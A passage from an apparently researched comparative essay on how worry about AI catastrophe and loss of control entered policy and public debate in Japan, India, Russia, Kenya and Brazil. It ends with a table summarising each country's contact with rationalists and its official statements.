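Outside this circle, there seems to be little worry about AI catastrophe. *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* says existential risks are "almost unheard of" among politicians and the public, though its author is asking for money and so has a reason to stress this. The chair of Tokyo's rationality group suspects in *Why don't we proceed with the discussion in Japanese and English* that abstract arguments for AI safety will never take hold in Japan, and recommends tying them to a local context. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, on Japan's AI strategy, distinguishes "real social risks" from "anxiety" about the survival of humanity.

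Masaaki Taira, Japan's digital minister for most of 2025, called the loss of human control over AI the ultimate danger, according to Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age*. He wants governments, including China's, to manage AI as they learned to manage nuclear weapons. Taira was addressing an international audience, so his speech is weak evidence of what the cabinet thinks.

### Why India's institute left out loss of control

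Indian officials knew of the worry about controlling AI before they planned their safety institute. In November 2023 their government signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". But IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced the institute that January without mentioning the issue. The same event advertised more than 18,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, which were closer to what India wanted.

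In December 2023, when India hosted an international meeting on AI, its negotiators had told the Carnegie Endowment that access to computing power mattered at least as much as safety and risk, which they regarded as the main focus of Britain and the United States. In December 2024 a minister told the upper house of parliament that the government had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies about India's AI safety institute. The projects listed in the minister's answer, in Rajya Sabha (2024), include tools for explaining AI decisions and auditing algorithms. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* had also urged the institute to look for harms specific to India's many languages and communities. For example, a laboratory in London is unlikely to discover that a chatbot gives bad medical advice in Bhojpuri.

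Loss of control entered Indian policy ten months later, in the national guidelines of November 2025. Lukmaan IAS's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a summary for civil service candidates, lists it among six kinds of risk, alongside malicious use and systemic risks, though Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework* describes the guidelines as concerned with bias, exclusion and lack of transparency. The labels "loss of control", "malicious use" and "systemic risks" also appear in the international scientific report that Bengio chairs. Balaraman Ravindran, who led the committee that drafted the guidelines, had represented India on that report's advisory panel. Borrowing from the report can explain the addition of loss of control, but the research-lead hypothesis can't, because India was no closer to the front of AI research than in January.

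Narendra Modi has stressed human control in another sense. At the G20 in November 2025 he said that "ultimate responsibility for decision-making must always remain with human beings", according to The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*. He named deepfakes, crime and terrorism as the dangers. His sentence resembles Burnham's, but a country could hold a person formally responsible for every decision and still lose control of the machine advising that person. The Indian text closest to Burnham's concern is *India's AI Gambit*, in which the strategic think tank NatStrat advises the government to adopt procedures for dealing with "out of control" AI systems.

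### Russia had the readers

The rationalists' argument reached Russian readers earlier than most. Alexey Turchin, a Moscow writer and transhumanist, translated texts by Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the late 2000s, and in 2008 he published a popular book whose title means "War and 25 Other Scenarios of the End of the World". He later wrote for LessWrong and, with the American engineer David Denkenberger, classified the ways AI could cause a global catastrophe. They argued that AI could cause different disasters at different levels of ability, so people should not wait for superintelligence before worrying.

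Rationalist culture also spread in Russia. In 2018 more than 7,000 people gave a total of 11.4 million roubles to print Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel in Russian, over ten times the organisers' target. Moscow also had a rationalist meeting place. Rationalism seems to have been more successful in Russia than in China, as Lao Mein describes it.

It had little visible effect on the Russian state. Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in September 2017 that AI brought "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict", and that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia's 2019 national AI strategy focused on the opportunities. Russia did not take part in the Bletchley summit, and in 2026 its diplomats were still resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

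One exception is a code of AI ethics that large Russian technology companies drew up with government bodies and signed in October 2021. Under its clause on the "recursive self-improvement" of AI systems, developers should help identify ways of creating "strong" AI and prevent the threats it may bring, and the state should control the use of such AI. Rationalists often use the phrase, but nothing connects Turchin to the people who drafted the code, and Soviet readers had known about the idea of thinking machines for decades. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov lectured in 1961 on whether automata could think and live, and Stanisław Lem's *Summa Technologiae* came out in Russian in 1968. Because the code is voluntary, the clause is better evidence that its drafters knew of the idea than that they were determined to act on it.

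The Russian case suggests that books and enthusiasts aren't enough to get a government to act. In Britain, sympathisers could take jobs inside a ministry, and the heads of leading AI laboratories could tell the prime minister they were worried. Turchin's readers had no such access to government, and Russia had no laboratory near the frontier of AI whose director might have alarmed Putin.

### Kenya, Brazil and the charge of a rich country's worry

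Most people who work on AI catastrophe in Africa have ties to the West. Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan legal scholar, leads the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers in AI safety and governance, and has been an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2024 he and several colleagues published "Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI" with a Canadian think tank. These countries would share in any disaster, and most have less money to prepare for one. The Nairobi-based African Centre for Technology Studies was among the outside reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though reviewing a report doesn't mean sharing its concerns.

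Effective altruists also started the Latin American groups. In 2022 some founded Condor Camp to interest Brazilian students in existential risks. Others set up Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("Global Catastrophic Risks"), which writes policy proposals in Spanish.

Critics say that worry about AI catastrophe distracts from harms people already suffer. Timnit Gebru, who grew up in Ethiopia and runs a research institute in the United States, wrote a reply to the March 2023 pause letter with three co-authors. They said the letter's hypothetical risks were the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms" of present AI. Longtermism, a view popular among effective altruists, gives great weight to the distant future. In *The New Empire of AI* (2024), Rachel Adams, who heads a research centre in South Africa, argues that AI is widening the gap between rich and poor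 countries. Latin American researchers who met in Montevideo in March 2023 issued a declaration about human rights and the region's own needs and cultures.

Extinction would kill people in Nairobi as well as London. The critics argue more convincingly that a ministry with three AI specialists can't study every danger, and that workers who label violent images for foreign companies need help now. Neither side can easily claim to speak for a local view free of foreign influence. If Abungu's worry counts as imported because of Cambridge, so does Gebru's criticism, which she wrote during an American dispute.

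| Country | Contact with rationalists | Research position | Official statements on loss of control | Explanation the case favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Very close since 2005 | Home of Google DeepMind, otherwise well behind | Frequent since 2023, strongest in November 2026 | Diffusion, but only once AI had visibly improved |
| Japan | Small but direct, through texts and then people | Behind the United States and China | A former minister calls it the ultimate danger | Diffusion, with a local remedy |
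| India | Little in government | Many engineers, few leading models | Missing at the institute's launch, one listed risk ten months later | Diffusion through an international report |
| Russia | Early and enthusiastic | Far from the front | A clause in a voluntary code of 2021 | Diffusion to readers, with little effect on the state |
| Kenya | A few researchers | No frontier models | Signed the Bletchley Declaration | Diffusion among specialists |
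| Brazil | Student groups | No frontier models | Signed the Bletchley Declaration | Unclear |

The British row has by far the best evidence. The evidence for Japan's official position is one politician's speech, and for India's it is a secondary summary of its guidelines. The cell on India's contact with rationalists is a guess based on the absence of known links, and it may be wrong because so many Indian engineers work in California. For Kenya and Brazil, a signature on a text that British diplomats prepared is weak evidence of national opinion, and evidence from a few organisations doesn't show where most worried Kenyans or Brazilians got the idea.
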